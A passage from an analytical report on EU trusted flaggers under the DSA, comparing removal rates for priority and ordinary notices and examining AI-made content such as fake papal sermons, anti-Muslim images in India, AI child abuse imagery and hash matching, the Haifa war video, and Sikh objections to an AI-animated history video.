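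This denial was easier to test than his first. Travel records could show whether he had been to Canada, and a doctor could confirm the scar, although compression might hide it in a poor video. His change from "AI-generated" to "a man in a mask" counts somewhat against him, though people often use "AI" loosely for any fake. If his later account is right, a perfect AI detector would have classified the video as real, and a flagger who relied on the detector alone would have wrongly concluded that Mann did it.

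The religious penalty came before it was settled whether the content was AI-made. Mann said that by 25 June, boards outside Sikh temples were urging people to boycott him on the Akal Takht's orders. On 7 July Giani Harpreet Singh, the leader of a Sikh political party, was still asking Mann to make the truth of the forensic report public, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਗਿਆਨੀ ਹਰਪ੍ਰੀਤ ਸਿੰਘ ਦਾ ਵੱਡਾ ਬਿਆਨ* (2026). Under India's rules on impersonation complaints, a platform would have had two hours to decide on a complaint.

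## Do priority notices get content removed?

Platforms take down or block most of what trusted flaggers report. It is much less clear how much of this is due to priority, because few people have compared priority notices with ordinary ones about similar content. The best-known figure, a removal rate of 97%, comes almost entirely from notices that had no legal priority.

### What the 97% consists of

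Point de Contact is a French hotline that takes reports of illegal content from the public and from INHOPE, an international network of child-protection hotlines. Arcom made it a trusted flagger on 27 March 2025. According to Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025*, it received 122,317 reports that year. Its four lawyers processed 79,691 of them and judged 45,086 items illegal. The hotline sent 29,640 notices, and 28,800 of the flagged items, or 97%, have since gone offline.

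Nearly nine in ten of those notices went to the French hosting provider OVHcloud. Abusers were using an image-hosting site on its servers to upload and trade child abuse material, and 26,447 of the 26,543 notices to OVHcloud concerned such images. Only four of the reported items stayed online. Excluding notices to OVHcloud, Point de Contact's removal rate was 73%.

Article 22 of the DSA gives trusted flaggers priority only on online platforms, and OVHcloud is a host. The recipients can be split by whether they had to give priority:

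| Recipient | Notices | Removed | Duty to give priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud | 26,543 | over 99% | No |
| Other hosts and internet providers | 2,382 | 75% | No |
| Very large platforms (over 45 million monthly EU users) | 571 | 58% | Yes |
| Other online platforms | 144 | 88% | Yes |

At most 715 notices, or 2.4% of the total, could have had legal priority, and platforms removed the content reported in 459 of them (64%). The number that actually had priority is lower, because some notices were sent before Arcom's decision or before the platforms had set up access.

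Very large platforms removed a smaller share of the content the hotline reported than hosts that were not required to prioritize its notices. This probably has more to do with the type of content than with the reporting channel. Nearly all the notices to the other hosts and internet providers concerned child abuse or sexual violence, while 65% of those to very large platforms concerned illegal speech, which is harder to judge. The very large platforms removed 88% of the items reported as child abuse, 86% of those reported as sexual violence and 50% of those reported as illegal speech.

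Point de Contact's notices about false news, the category closest to an invented sermon, had the worst results. The hotline sent 62 of them to X, Facebook, Telegram and Substack under a French press law that bans some kinds of false news, and the platforms removed none of the items. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok removed 19 of the 26 items it reported for impersonation. These numbers are small, and the hotline does not say how many items were AI-made. Still, a bishop whose face a scammer has used would probably have more success reporting impersonation than false news.

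The hotline counts an item as removed once people in France can no longer reach it, whether or not the company replied. OVHcloud confirmed 16 removals, and the other 26,523 items disappeared without a reply. The notices may well have caused most of these removals, but a site's own moderators, the police or the uploader could also have taken an item down. The hotline alerts the police first, and it reports that some illegal items disappear before it notifies the host. It also checks open cases daily and sends up to two reminders, so its removal rates reflect this follow-up as well as its priority status.

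### Two flaggers, one platform

Licra, the French anti-racism league, began work as a trusted flagger in October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel signaleur de confiance* (2026) covers the five months to February 2026, during which Licra sent 340 items to X. X removed or blocked 89% of them. It replied to 97% of the notices, nearly always within 24 hours.

Point de Contact sent X 388 notices in 2025, and X removed or blocked about half of the items. Both organisations were trusted flaggers for most or all of these periods, both cite French law, and both count content blocked in France as a success. Their results differ as much as many people would expect a trusted flagger's to differ from an ordinary user's.

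Part of the difference comes from the 57 false-news notices to X, all of which X refused. Without them, the hotline's rate on X rises to 60%, which is also its rate for hate speech alone. The two periods overlap only from October to December 2025, so X may also have changed its practice over time. Licra's choice of cases probably matters too. It passed on only 115 of the 330 reports it received from the public. The rest concerned posts that broke no criminal law, fell outside its remit, were already gone, or could not be found. A lawyer then assesses each notice, and a senior colleague checks it before it goes out.

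When X acted on Licra's notices, it usually blocked the post only in the EU, so people elsewhere could still see it. Licra argues that many of these posts also break X's own rules and that X should delete them everywhere.

Licra's results on other platforms vary:

| Platform | Removed or blocked | Speed of reply |
|---|---|---|
| X (340 items) | 89% | 97% answered, nearly all within 24 hours |
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads (69 items) | 78% | 81% answered, 95% of those within 48 hours |
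| TikTok | No percentage given | All answered, 82% within 24 hours |
| Discord | No percentage given | About seven days or more |

These are reply times rather than removal times, since a fast reply can be a refusal. Licra found that Discord sometimes made opposite decisions about identical items. Licra could send YouTube very few notices because it had no efficient way to report comments there.

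Licra does not count AI-made items separately, but it found many TikTok videos that used AI to make the French fitness influencer Tibo InShape appear to make racist remarks. It wants platforms to develop tools for detecting AI-made hate and to mention synthetic content explicitly in their rules. Neither Licra's figures nor the hotline's can show whether platforms remove AI-made hate more or less often than other hate content.

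### How do ordinary notices fare?

A removal rate of 58% or 89% is hard to interpret without a rate for ordinary notices. Das NETTZ's *Between Click and Consequence*, a German evaluation of reporting systems, cites a test by HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. Large platforms removed 44% of the 151 items HateAid reported as illegal. The figure rose to 54% after HateAid used the platforms' internal appeals.

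The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita sent Facebook notices about 58 fraudulent posts through the legal reporting form. A week later, 93% were still online. When Maldita reported posts as breaches of Facebook's own rules, Facebook removed only 17% of them. Fake-clergy adverts are a kind of fraud, so this test is more relevant to the bishop's case than any figure on hate speech.

The gap between Licra's 89% and HateAid's 44% can't be attributed to trusted flagger status alone, because the two organisations reported different items to different mixes of platforms at different times. Fast replies are also weak evidence of the status's effect. Das NETTZ notes that platforms processed some ordinary notices in under two minutes, which suggests that software made the decision.

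The monitoring rounds under the EU's 2016 code of conduct on hate speech came closer to a fair comparison. Civil society groups reported hate speech over several weeks, partly as ordinary users and partly through priority channels. Across both routes, companies removed 71% of the reported content in 2020, 62.5% in 2021 and 63.6% in 2022. Priority notices had only a slim advantage in the 2021 round. Priority may do little, or the groups may have saved the priority channel for harder cases, as Licra and CEJI did, which would hide some of the benefit.

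In Licra's earlier monitoring exercise, platforms removed or blocked 23 of its 39 reported items in France. Licra sent four posts again through the priority channel after ordinary reports had failed, which allows a very small comparison of the two channels on the same items. Instagram removed both of its posts and told Licra so. The Twitter post also disappeared, but Twitter sent no message, so Licra could not tell whether its priority status had made the difference. YouTube did not reply and left its post up.

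Three of the four posts came down after a first refusal, but a second request can also succeed without priority. HateAid's appeals led platforms to remove roughly 18% of the items they had at first left up. Four posts are too few to show whether priority notices do better than that.

### What the public records leave out

The figures that the DSA requires platforms to publish do not settle whether priority notices get content removed. Under Article 15, platforms must report how many notices came from trusted flaggers, what action they took on notices, and the median time they needed. The article does not expressly require a separate median for trusted flaggers. Even separate medians would need careful interpretation, because a platform that received reports of child abuse images from hotlines and reports of insults from ordinary users would handle the hotline notices faster even without giving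 them priority.

Platforms file a statement of reasons in the public database only when they restrict content. The database can therefore show how many restrictions followed a trusted flagger's notice, but not how many notices failed. Calculating a removal rate also requires the number of notices, which has to come from the flagger. Many fake-clergy adverts may never appear in the database, because platforms don't have to file statements for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

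Trusted flaggers whom Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed said that the database also leaves out restrictions it should include. The researchers showed them screenshots of its figures on trusted flaggers up to 5 November 2025. One interviewee guessed that the database held fewer than ten of their organisation's reports, although the organisation had sent tens of them. Another said that the figures did not reflect reality.

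The interviewees could only guess at the reasons. One thought that platforms were recording the removal of illegal content as enforcement of their own terms of service. Another had reported content under specific laws, and platforms had replied that it did not break their terms. If platforms treat legal notices as complaints about breaches of their terms, the database will undercount both illegal content and the work of the flaggers who found it.

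### The work behind a notice

Sekwenz and colleagues sent one email to each of the 46 trusted flaggers on the public list on 30 October 2025. Seven organisations agreed to interviews in time, a response rate of 15%. The researchers spoke to eight people for about an hour each and sorted what they said into six themes. They then held a 90-minute online workshop for seven people from five of the organisations, partly because the flaggers had asked to meet one another. Nobody at the workshop disputed any of the themes.

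Getting the status took one organisation six to seven months. The paperwork alone took "more than 200 hours of multiple people working on it". A flagger must then find the content, check it against the law, save the evidence, send the notice, log any confirmation, see whether the item is removed and record the result for its annual report. The organisation that reported the 200 hours also requires two people to assess every item. At three of the seven organisations, staff fitted flagging around their other work, and one interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied because there was no money in it.

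Platforms add to the work by capping the number of web addresses per report. Meta accepts 20 at a time, and one interviewee said their organisation had to split a single report into as many as 60 submissions. Before the DSA, the organisation could email Meta a full list. Another platform accepted ten addresses at a time through a link that expired after an hour. One platform asked for a personal phone number before it would open an account. The German consumer federation vzbv met the same problem with fraudulent adverts. Its staff report the software-generated adverts by hand through a form limited to ten entries, according to heise online. vzbv has complained to the German regulator about Google's handling of its notices.

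These caps can slow removal even when the decision is fast. If a scammer posts 200 copies of the fake bishop advert, a flagger needs ten reports under Meta's limit and 20 under a limit of ten. Some workshop participants got round Meta's cap by typing extra addresses into a free-text box, but worried that those items would be missing from Meta's confirmations and the public database.

The workshop also found that flaggers have no agreed way to measure priority. Some would time a removal from when they send the notice, others from when the platform confirms it, which may never happen. If a platform takes four days to confirm a notice and another day to act on it, the removal takes five days by the first method and one day by the second. When a platform removes items from a batch on different days, the end point is also unclear.

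Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often. Some of the flaggers they interviewed reported this, but the study did not compare notices or speak to platforms. Their evidence on the burdens is stronger, because flaggers know their own hours, budgets and forms. The seven flaggers who volunteered, out of 46, may still not be typical, and many had held the status for only a short time.

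### Meta's Trusted Partners

The figures on Meta above come from the EU's legal channel or from ordinary users. Meta's voluntary programme, Trusted Partners, also admits organisations outside the EU. In 2023 Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, published a review of the programme based on interviews with partner organisations. It found long delays, with some partners waiting months for an answer.

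The clearest change since then is in the EU, where Facebook, Instagram and Threads now take trusted flaggers' notices through a single portal. Licra says this makes its notices easier to follow up, but Meta still left about 13 of the 69 it sent unanswered. Licra's experience is also a poor guide to how Meta treats a partner in Cairo or Nairobi, because the DSA obliges Meta to give priority to a French trusted flagger but gives those partners no such right.

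On 30 November 2026 the European Commission announced legally binding commitments from Meta on how people in the EU report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and complain about decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. The commitments do not cover the Trusted Partners programme. If they work, ordinary notices should become more effective, and the advantage of a priority channel on Meta's platforms may shrink.

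### Why a high removal rate proves little

A high removal rate can arise even if priority has no effect, because trusted flaggers choose what to report. Suppose a platform removes 90% of clear cases and 30% of doubtful ones, whoever reports them:

| Sender | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger | 90 | 10 | 84 of 100 |
| Ordinary users | 30 | 70 | 48 of 100 |

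If a platform removes 90% of clear cases and 30% of others, the expected removal rate is 0.3 + 0.6*c*, where *c* is the share of clear cases. The flagger's rate is 36 points higher only because it sends more clear cases. Real flaggers also select what they send. Licra passed on about a third of the public's reports, and Sophie Taïeb of Crif attributed the organisation's removal rate of about 90% to careful selection. An interviewee in Sekwenz and colleagues' study reported a very high success rate and explained that intellectual property is "a little more black and white" than political content.

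The removal rate can also understate what a flagger contributes. Expertise matters most for posts that an ordinary reviewer would misread, such as the joke about showers under the bar mitzvah video. Licra says that coded phrases and symbols often escape moderation even after repeated alerts. A flagger that concentrated on such posts would have a low removal rate but might do more good than one that reported open slurs. Regulators who judge flaggers by this rate will encourage them to report easy cases.

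Many items would have come down without the flagger's notice. A platform's software may find a known abuse image, or another user may report the same slur. Measuring what a notice achieves therefore requires comparing it with no notice at all. The value of priority is the difference between a priority notice and an ordinary one about the same item, which may be much smaller than the effect of the notice itself.

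Finally, a platform may defer to the sender. In that case trusted flagger status does cause removals, but a flagged sermon would be removed whether or not it was lawful. Jahangir reports that the Commission's draft guidelines include, as an example of poor practice, a platform that treats notices from a public authority's department as removal orders. X clearly did not defer to Point de Contact, since it expressly refused 180 of the hotline's 388 notices. Telegram removed 124 of 132 items, which could reflect either deference or well-chosen notices.

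### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A randomised test could separate these explanations. A trusted flagger would collect several hundred illegal posts, and its lawyers would record the offence and the strength of each case before sending anything. Each post would then be randomly assigned to the priority channel or the ordinary form. The ordinary notices would use the same wording but come from an account that the platform did not associate with the flagger. The separate account is needed because X, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat told Point de Contact to use the standard legal form, so they may recognise a trusted flagger only by its name or account.

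The researchers would check every post at fixed times after sending, such as one day and one week, from inside and outside the EU. They would count removals, regional blocks and refusals separately, and note later reversals. Because random assignment would spread clear and doubtful cases evenly between the two groups, any large difference in removal would be due to the channel. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% at the usual thresholds for significance and power would take about 150 posts in each group. Licra reported more posts than that to X alone in five months.

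The test would have to exclude some content, such as child abuse images and direct threats, which nobody should report by the slower route for the sake of research. The flagger could resend any other post still online after a week through the priority channel, so that no victim went without that channel for long. To see whether a second request works even without priority, the flagger could first report a random half of those posts again as an ordinary user.

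Testing whether platforms defer to priority flaggers is harder, because a flagger that knowingly reported lawful posts would break its duty of accuracy and could lose its status. Independent lawyers could instead review the doubtful cases afterwards, without knowing which channel the flagger had used. If the priority channel led to more removals of posts they judged lawful, the platform was deferring to the sender. Approved researchers could use the DSA's data-access rules to request data from very large platforms on how long each notice waited and whether a person looked at it.

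An easier check would use the dates Point de Contact lists for when each platform confirmed its access as a trusted flagger: YouTube on 15 April 2025, TikTok on 22 April, X on 9 May, and Facebook and Instagram on 20 May. If priority matters, removals should have become faster on each platform soon after its own date, and not on the others. The hotline sent most platforms fewer than 60 notices all year, so only X offers enough cases for a serious attempt. With only one platform, researchers could not rule out that a change in X's general policy that month explained any difference.

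## Does flagging reduce harm from AI-made content?

Taking down an AI-made post reduces harm only if people would otherwise have seen it and no copy takes its place. AI makes both conditions harder to meet, because someone whose fake is removed can generate another within minutes. Results depend heavily on the kind of content. For example, reports to platforms have not stopped the supply of fake papal sermons. But a hotline that identifies one child abuse image can help dozens of companies block copies of it.

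### Pope Leo's fake sermons

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, and by early June the news agency AFP had found dozens of YouTube and TikTok pages publishing AI-made sermons and speeches in his voice or under his name. According to PTV News' report on the findings, *AI-generated Pope sermons flood video-sharing platforms*, AFP showed YouTube 26 of these channels. YouTube terminated 16 for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, terminated another for breaching its terms of service, and stopped six more from earning money through its partner programme. TikTok removed 11 accounts with over 1.3 million followers in total.

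YouTube acted against 23 of the 26 channels, which compares well with the removal rates of many trusted flaggers. But AFP is a news agency and was investigating a story, and a company has an obvious reason to answer a reporter quickly. The case is good evidence that outsiders can find fakes that platforms have missed, but it only weakly supports the idea that a formal flagging role would help.

Because YouTube relied mainly on its spam rules, its reviewers did not have to compare each sermon with what the pope had actually said. A diocese in a voluntary programme could likewise report how a channel behaves as well as what its clips contain. Legal notices under the DSA are less well suited to this because they must identify specific illegal items.

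The removals came after most of the harm. Many of the YouTube clips already had tens of thousands of views. A Spanish-language TikTok video of the pope appearing to preach about supportive women had 9.6 million, and another, which fooled viewers despite its AI label, had 32.9 million. No video on the pope's official Instagram page had more than six million views.

In September 2025 the Vatican's communications department said it had reported hundreds of fake accounts, mostly on YouTube, according to Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025). New ones appeared as quickly as others came down. The department received dozens of reports about fake accounts every day and said it could not publicly refute them all. These figures count reports, not removals, so they don't give a removal rate. The department cannot become a trusted flagger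 because Vatican City is outside the EU.

Fake clergy were still fooling people in 2026. Angelus News describes a video of an invented bishop driving immigration agents from the steps of a church, and other videos that repeat the script word for word with different invented bishops. There might have been more such fakes without the Vatican's reports, but nobody has measured that.

### Anti-Muslim images in India

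The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* reports a much lower removal rate. The researchers chose 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that had large followings and regularly posted hateful content. They identified 1,326 AI-made images and videos targeting Muslims that these accounts posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Some of these sexualised Muslim women, some showed Muslims as snakes wearing skullcaps, and others illustrated conspiracy theories such as "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims are sabotaging India's trains.

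The posts drew 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.5 million of these were views, nearly all on X. Likes, comments and shares came to about 2.8 million, most of them on Instagram, although X had more of the posts. Because the researchers picked accounts known for hate, the figures don't show how common such images are on Indian social media.

Of the 1,326 posts, 187 were reported for breaking the platforms' community guidelines. The platforms had removed one of them, a post on X, by the time the researchers wrote up their findings. X removed or blocked 89% of what Licra, the French anti-racism league, reported. But Licra cited French criminal law while the Indian reports relied on the platforms' own rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much Licra's trusted flagger status mattered.

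A local Muslim organisation could still contribute knowledge that a reviewer may lack. Somebody unfamiliar with "Rail Jihad" might see only a drawing of a man beside a railway track. Many images also made violence look harmless by using cheerful animation styles, including one resembling Studio Ghibli films. But explaining the image helps only if the platform is willing to enforce its rules, and with one removal in 187, a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the whole problem.

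An AI label would do little here, because nobody believes that the snake in the skullcap is real. The harm comes from the insult and the hostility it encourages. Acting against accounts might achieve more than acting against single posts, since each account in the sample posted an average of four to five of the images. Platforms had given 86 of the accounts verified status.

### Child abuse images and digital fingerprints

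The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, looks for child abuse material online and works with technology companies to remove it. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF counted 6,310 realistic AI-made images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

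The number of AI-made abuse videos the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found grew even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The IWF records material as AI-made only when the source or the file's metadata shows it, so the true numbers may be higher. Analysts can sometimes recognise a synthetic image only because they know the child and know the scene never happened.

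When assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) judge that an image shows child abuse, software turns the file into a hash, a string of letters and numbers that works as a digital fingerprint. The IWF adds the hash to a list, and companies that use the list hash each new upload and block any file that matches. At the end of 2025 the list had 3.2 million hashes and 54 IWF member companies subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, requires services to use this kind of matching under its codes of practice.

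Changing one pixel is enough to give an image file a new exact fingerprint, so companies also use perceptual fingerprints, which reflect what an image looks like. Digital Watch's *IWF challenges misconceptions about child abuse detection technologies* explains that tools such as PhotoDNA can recognise a known image after somebody has modified or resized it.

Under UK law, a realistic AI-made abuse image counts as a photograph, so it goes on the same list as images of real abuse. Cartoon-style images are also illegal and go on a separate list. The IWF reports that national definitions still differ elsewhere in Europe, and in March 2026 negotiators were still working on a directive that would explicitly address AI-made material.

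This is the strongest case for giving an NGO a formal role. The image itself is illegal, so an assessor doesn't need to know who posted it, what the caption said or where the viewer lives. Material that meets Interpol's baseline standard is illegal in all 196 member countries. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to post such an image on a social network, so automatic blocking removes very little lawful speech. Blocking also spares platform staff and IWF analysts from looking at the same abuse again and again.

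Speech doesn't have these advantages. If a flagger added the fake bishop's medicine advert to a shared list, the software would block the scammer's copies, but it could also block the diocese's warning, a news report that showed the clip and a fact-checker's analysis of it. A mistaken fingerprint also affects every service that uses the list, whereas a mistaken notice affects one post. The video that appeared to show Punjab's chief minister desecrating portraits of the Sikh gurus would be a worse case. If either side in that dispute could have put it on a shared list, the recording might have disappeared from many platforms before anyone had established what it showed.

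Matching can work for speech if the search is narrower. For example, a platform that has judged the medicine advert fraudulent could look for copies among its advertisements, where few people would be posting the clip as news. Users would still need a way to challenge a match.

Even for abuse images, fingerprints block only copies of images that someone has already found. An offender can train a small add-on to an image generator on 20 to 30 pictures of a particular child in as little as 15 minutes, then keep producing new images offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such add-ons and models on a single dark web forum.

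The same limit affects teenagers whose classmates make fake nudes of them. The IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, which lets children in the UK report sexual images of themselves and works to keep those images off the internet. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some may have involved ordinary editing rather than AI. According to the English safeguarding board ESCB, 268 reports involving suspected fakes had led to action on confirmed abuse material by the end of June.

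Blocking a single picture can help these children a great deal, because much of the harm comes from its circulation. But most victims probably never contact a hotline. Fortune (2026) cites research by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which one in 17 young people said they had experienced deepfake abuse.

### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a 23-second AI-made video of ruined buildings. Text on the video read "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The video drew more than 700,000 views.

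Six users reported an AI-generated video nine times, but no human reviewer at Meta looked at it, according to the Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. A Meta classifier flagged the video as possible misinformation and sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day. They never rated it because Meta sends them more than they can review. AFP had already debunked a very similar video, and the Board thought Meta's matching system might have missed this one because somebody had added text to it.

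The users' reports were probably less helpful than they could have been. They cited terrorism, violence, fraud and scams, according to the Oversight Board's 2025 notice of the case, and the user who appealed gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. A skilled flagger would have sent Meta a link to AFP's work. Outside expertise should be most useful in cases like this.

Yet expertise alone would not have got the video removed, because Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The Board agreed that the video did not meet this threshold and added that misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. It decided that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label.

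A flagger would have had trouble getting even that label. Meta could automatically attach its ordinary AI label only to still images, so for videos it relied on uploaders to disclose that they had used AI, which someone running a fake news page has no reason to do. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply the "High Risk AI" label, after somebody had escalated the post to them. They first examined this video after the Board selected the case, and concluded that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board found versions of the video still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks after the first post, all unlabelled.

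The Board called this reliance on self-disclosure and escalation inadequate for the volume and speed of AI-made content. It also found it unacceptable that Meta had considered the lack of flags from independent experts, such as local partners, when deciding that the post did not break its misinformation rules. One reason was that many Trusted Partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive.

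If a platform treats a partner's silence as a sign that content is harmless, a religious minority without a partner is at a disadvantage even before anyone reviews a post about it. A small partner organisation may also be silent because its only moderator is unavailable or because the platform ignored its earlier messages. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta stop depending on outside signals and look for dangerous misinformation itself during crises.

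An investigation of the page finally led to the video's removal. After the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting their identity, being linked to a disabled account, and using abusive methods to increase engagement. This also took down the page, which had 161,000 followers and had been eligible to earn money from viewers. As with the papal channels, the operators' conduct gave the platform a clearer ground for removal than the falsity of any one clip.

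Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on an individual post, but it can reject policy recommendations, as WITNESS points out.

### Volume against capacity

The published figures show how little of this material human flaggers can examine:

| Who or what does the checking | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licra, items sent to X and Meta | 409 | Five months |
| Point de Contact's four lawyers, reports processed | 79,691 | 2025 |
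| IWF, reports assessed | 451,210 | 2025 |
| Image Intercept, files compared with the IWF's list | 12,607,541 | 2025 |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Image Intercept*, a tool that helps smaller companies check uploads, produced 16,339 confirmed matches from 12.6 million files in its first year, or about one in every 770. Each of Point de Contact's lawyers processed almost 20,000 reports in 2025. At that pace, about 630 lawyers would need a year to check the same files by hand. Processing a report is not the same work as checking a file, but the gap is large enough that a much better comparison would still show that the tool can check far more files than people can by hand.

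Licra sent X and Meta about 82 items a month. At that rate it would need about 16 months to report the 1,326 Indian posts, which came from only 297 accounts. This understates Licra's capacity because it leaves out the items Licra sent to other platforms.

AI-made images have not yet overwhelmed the IWF. They accounted for 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, and if the pace of early 2026 continued all year, they would still amount to less than 3% of the 2025 total. The greater strain may fall on the police, who have to work out whether an image shows a real child in danger and have less time to help real children when they search for ones who do not exist.

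Flaggers with limited capacity can achieve more by reporting the most viewed content first. Most fake papal videos that Catholic World Report found had no more than a few hundred views, while one about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk had over 445,000 in its first week. It would take nearly 1,500 videos with 300 views each to match that total.

Speed matters for the few videos that spread widely. If the Kirk video's views had arrived evenly through the week, removing it after one day would have prevented about 381,000 of them, and removing it after four days about 191,000. But views rarely arrive evenly, and removal would prevent far fewer if a video peaked on its first day. Platforms can see which clips are growing fastest, while outside flaggers usually see only total views. Sharing growth data with flaggers might help more than giving them a faster reporting form.

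### Labels, provenance and limits in the tools

A label can reach every viewer without anyone deciding that a post is illegal, but viewers have to see and understand it. YouTube put its label for altered content near the bottom of a description that viewers had to open, although it later applied a more prominent one to some of the videos on the channels AFP had reported. A label can also fail when it is present, as it did on the TikTok clip with 32.9 million views.

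Meta's "High Risk AI" label does not automatically reduce a post's reach, though users who try to share the post may see a warning. Some members of the Oversight Board wanted Meta to also demote labeled posts or remove them from recommendations, as it already does when fact-checkers rate a post false. If the words of a fake sermon are harmless, this may be better than deleting it, since viewers could still find the video but the platform would no longer promote it.

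Provenance records could let platforms apply labels without relying on flaggers or on uploaders to disclose AI use. The Oversight Board was concerned by reports that Meta attached such records inconsistently, even to output from its own AI tools. Users can also strip the records before posting. The records would help most with deceptive content, such as the Haifa video, and hardly at all with the Indian images, which were often obviously AI-made.

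Churches can also make genuine statements easier to find. The Vatican tells people to check quotations against its websites and has launched a service that gives parishes direct access to original texts, according to Vanguard. Father Rafael Capó, a priest in Miami, told the Catholic news service OSV News that impersonators had used his identity to ask followers for money. He said that reporting them was very difficult, but that getting the platforms to verify his own profiles had started to help. Verification lets followers check whether a profile is genuine, though it does not remove the fakes.

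Limits built into generating tools act before there is anything to flag. The IWF wants binding rules that would make companies build models unable to produce abuse images, which is realistic because a model can refuse such images in every context. Hateful images are harder to prevent this way. A tool could refuse to draw a religious group as snakes, but an image of a man beside a railway line may become hateful only when somebody adds a caption. A tool that refused every realistic image of a pope would also block satire and historical films.

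Limits on AI tools also don't restrict people who run modified models on their own computers. Britain has therefore made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse material or to distribute such a model. Its government also plans to let designated bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this risk. This would give a hotline influence over what AI tools can make as well as what people post. But the IWF noted in its 2025 data report that companies had no legal duty to test their models before release.

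## What happens when a religious authority judges content?

When a diocese denies that its bishop advertised an ointment, it is giving evidence about a fact. But when a religious authority objects that content breaks a rule of the faith, the objection applies even if nobody is deceived. Sikh authorities objected to an AI-animated video on these grounds in May 2025, and the video was offline about a day after it appeared.

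### Dhruv Rathee's video

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, whose channel had 28.6 million followers, uploaded a video of nearly 25 minutes called "The Sikh Warrior Who Terrified the Mughals". He deleted it the next day, according to The Tribune's *The story behind Dhruv Rathee's AI visuals of Sikh gurus* (2025). Standing in front of AI-generated animation, Rathee told the life stories of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Sikh guru, who fought the Mughals and lost four sons, and the warrior Banda Singh Bahadur. ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* reports that he also used the video to advertise a workshop on making similar ones with AI tools.

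On the Monday, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, who heads the Akal Takht, said that Sikh principles forbid any visual representation or animation of the gurus, their families and Sikh martyrs. He demanded that Rathee remove the video and told the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), the elected body that manages historic Sikh temples, to ask government ministries for a takedown. The SGPC's president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, threatened legal action, according to The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down*. The BJP and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Sikh political party, also objected that day. A minister in the Delhi government said that the body managing Delhi's Sikh temples had sent a complaint to the police.

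Rathee said on Instagram that many people had liked the video and wanted it to stay up, but that he had removed it because some viewers felt strongly that any animated depiction of the gurus conflicted with their beliefs. He also said he did not want a political or religious controversy over what he called an educational project. He did not mention the police complaint or the threatened lawsuit, so it is unclear how much they influenced him.

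YouTube apparently never had to make a decision. Even if the SGPC had flagged the content through a priority channel, YouTube would probably have had no rule to enforce, and Indian officials would have struggled to show the malice that makes a religious insult a crime. Public pressure on the uploader worked, and a notice probably would not have.

Some critics had a different complaint, that the video got Sikh history wrong. Amarjit Singh, a professor at Guru Nanak Dev University in Amritsar, told ThePrint that it showed the Five Beloved, the first Sikhs whom Guru Gobind Singh initiated into the Khalsa order, wearing plumes that only the gurus wore. He said it also used the wrong ingredient in the initiation ceremony and incorrectly gave Sikh armies green flags. Rathee could have fixed these errors in a new version, and any historian could have checked the corrections, but no edit would have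 satisfied critics who objected to showing the guru at all.

The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses machine-written summaries, did not handle this distinction well. Its entry *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025) classes the affair as an AI incident that violated religious rights, but the monitor labels some of the individual news stories about it as background information. The second label is better, because freedom of religion protects a Sikh's right to follow the ban on images but doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

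### Who decides what Sikhs may depict?

The ban has changed over time. In 2003 the SGPC passed a resolution against actors playing the gurus. In 2014 it allowed an animated film about Guru Gobind Singh's four sons, and critics attacked the SGPC for paying 40 million rupees for the rights. Two years later it let government vans show the film across Punjab. A sub-committee extended the 2003 resolution to animation in 2019. In December 2022, citing repeated objections from congregations, the SGPC banned portrayals of the gurus and their families in all kinds of films "till further decision".

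Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the SGPC had become overly strict, though he accepted that it had to respect the feelings of the growing number of Sikhs who object. He thought the ban on actors was fully justified, because an actor who plays a guru will go on to play other roles. That reason doesn't apply to AI animation, where no actor appears on screen. Other Sikhs object to the image itself. Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s* quotes Malkeet Singh Bhawanigarh, who thinks such films push Sikhs towards idol worship and complained that the SGPC was still showing its animated film in villages.

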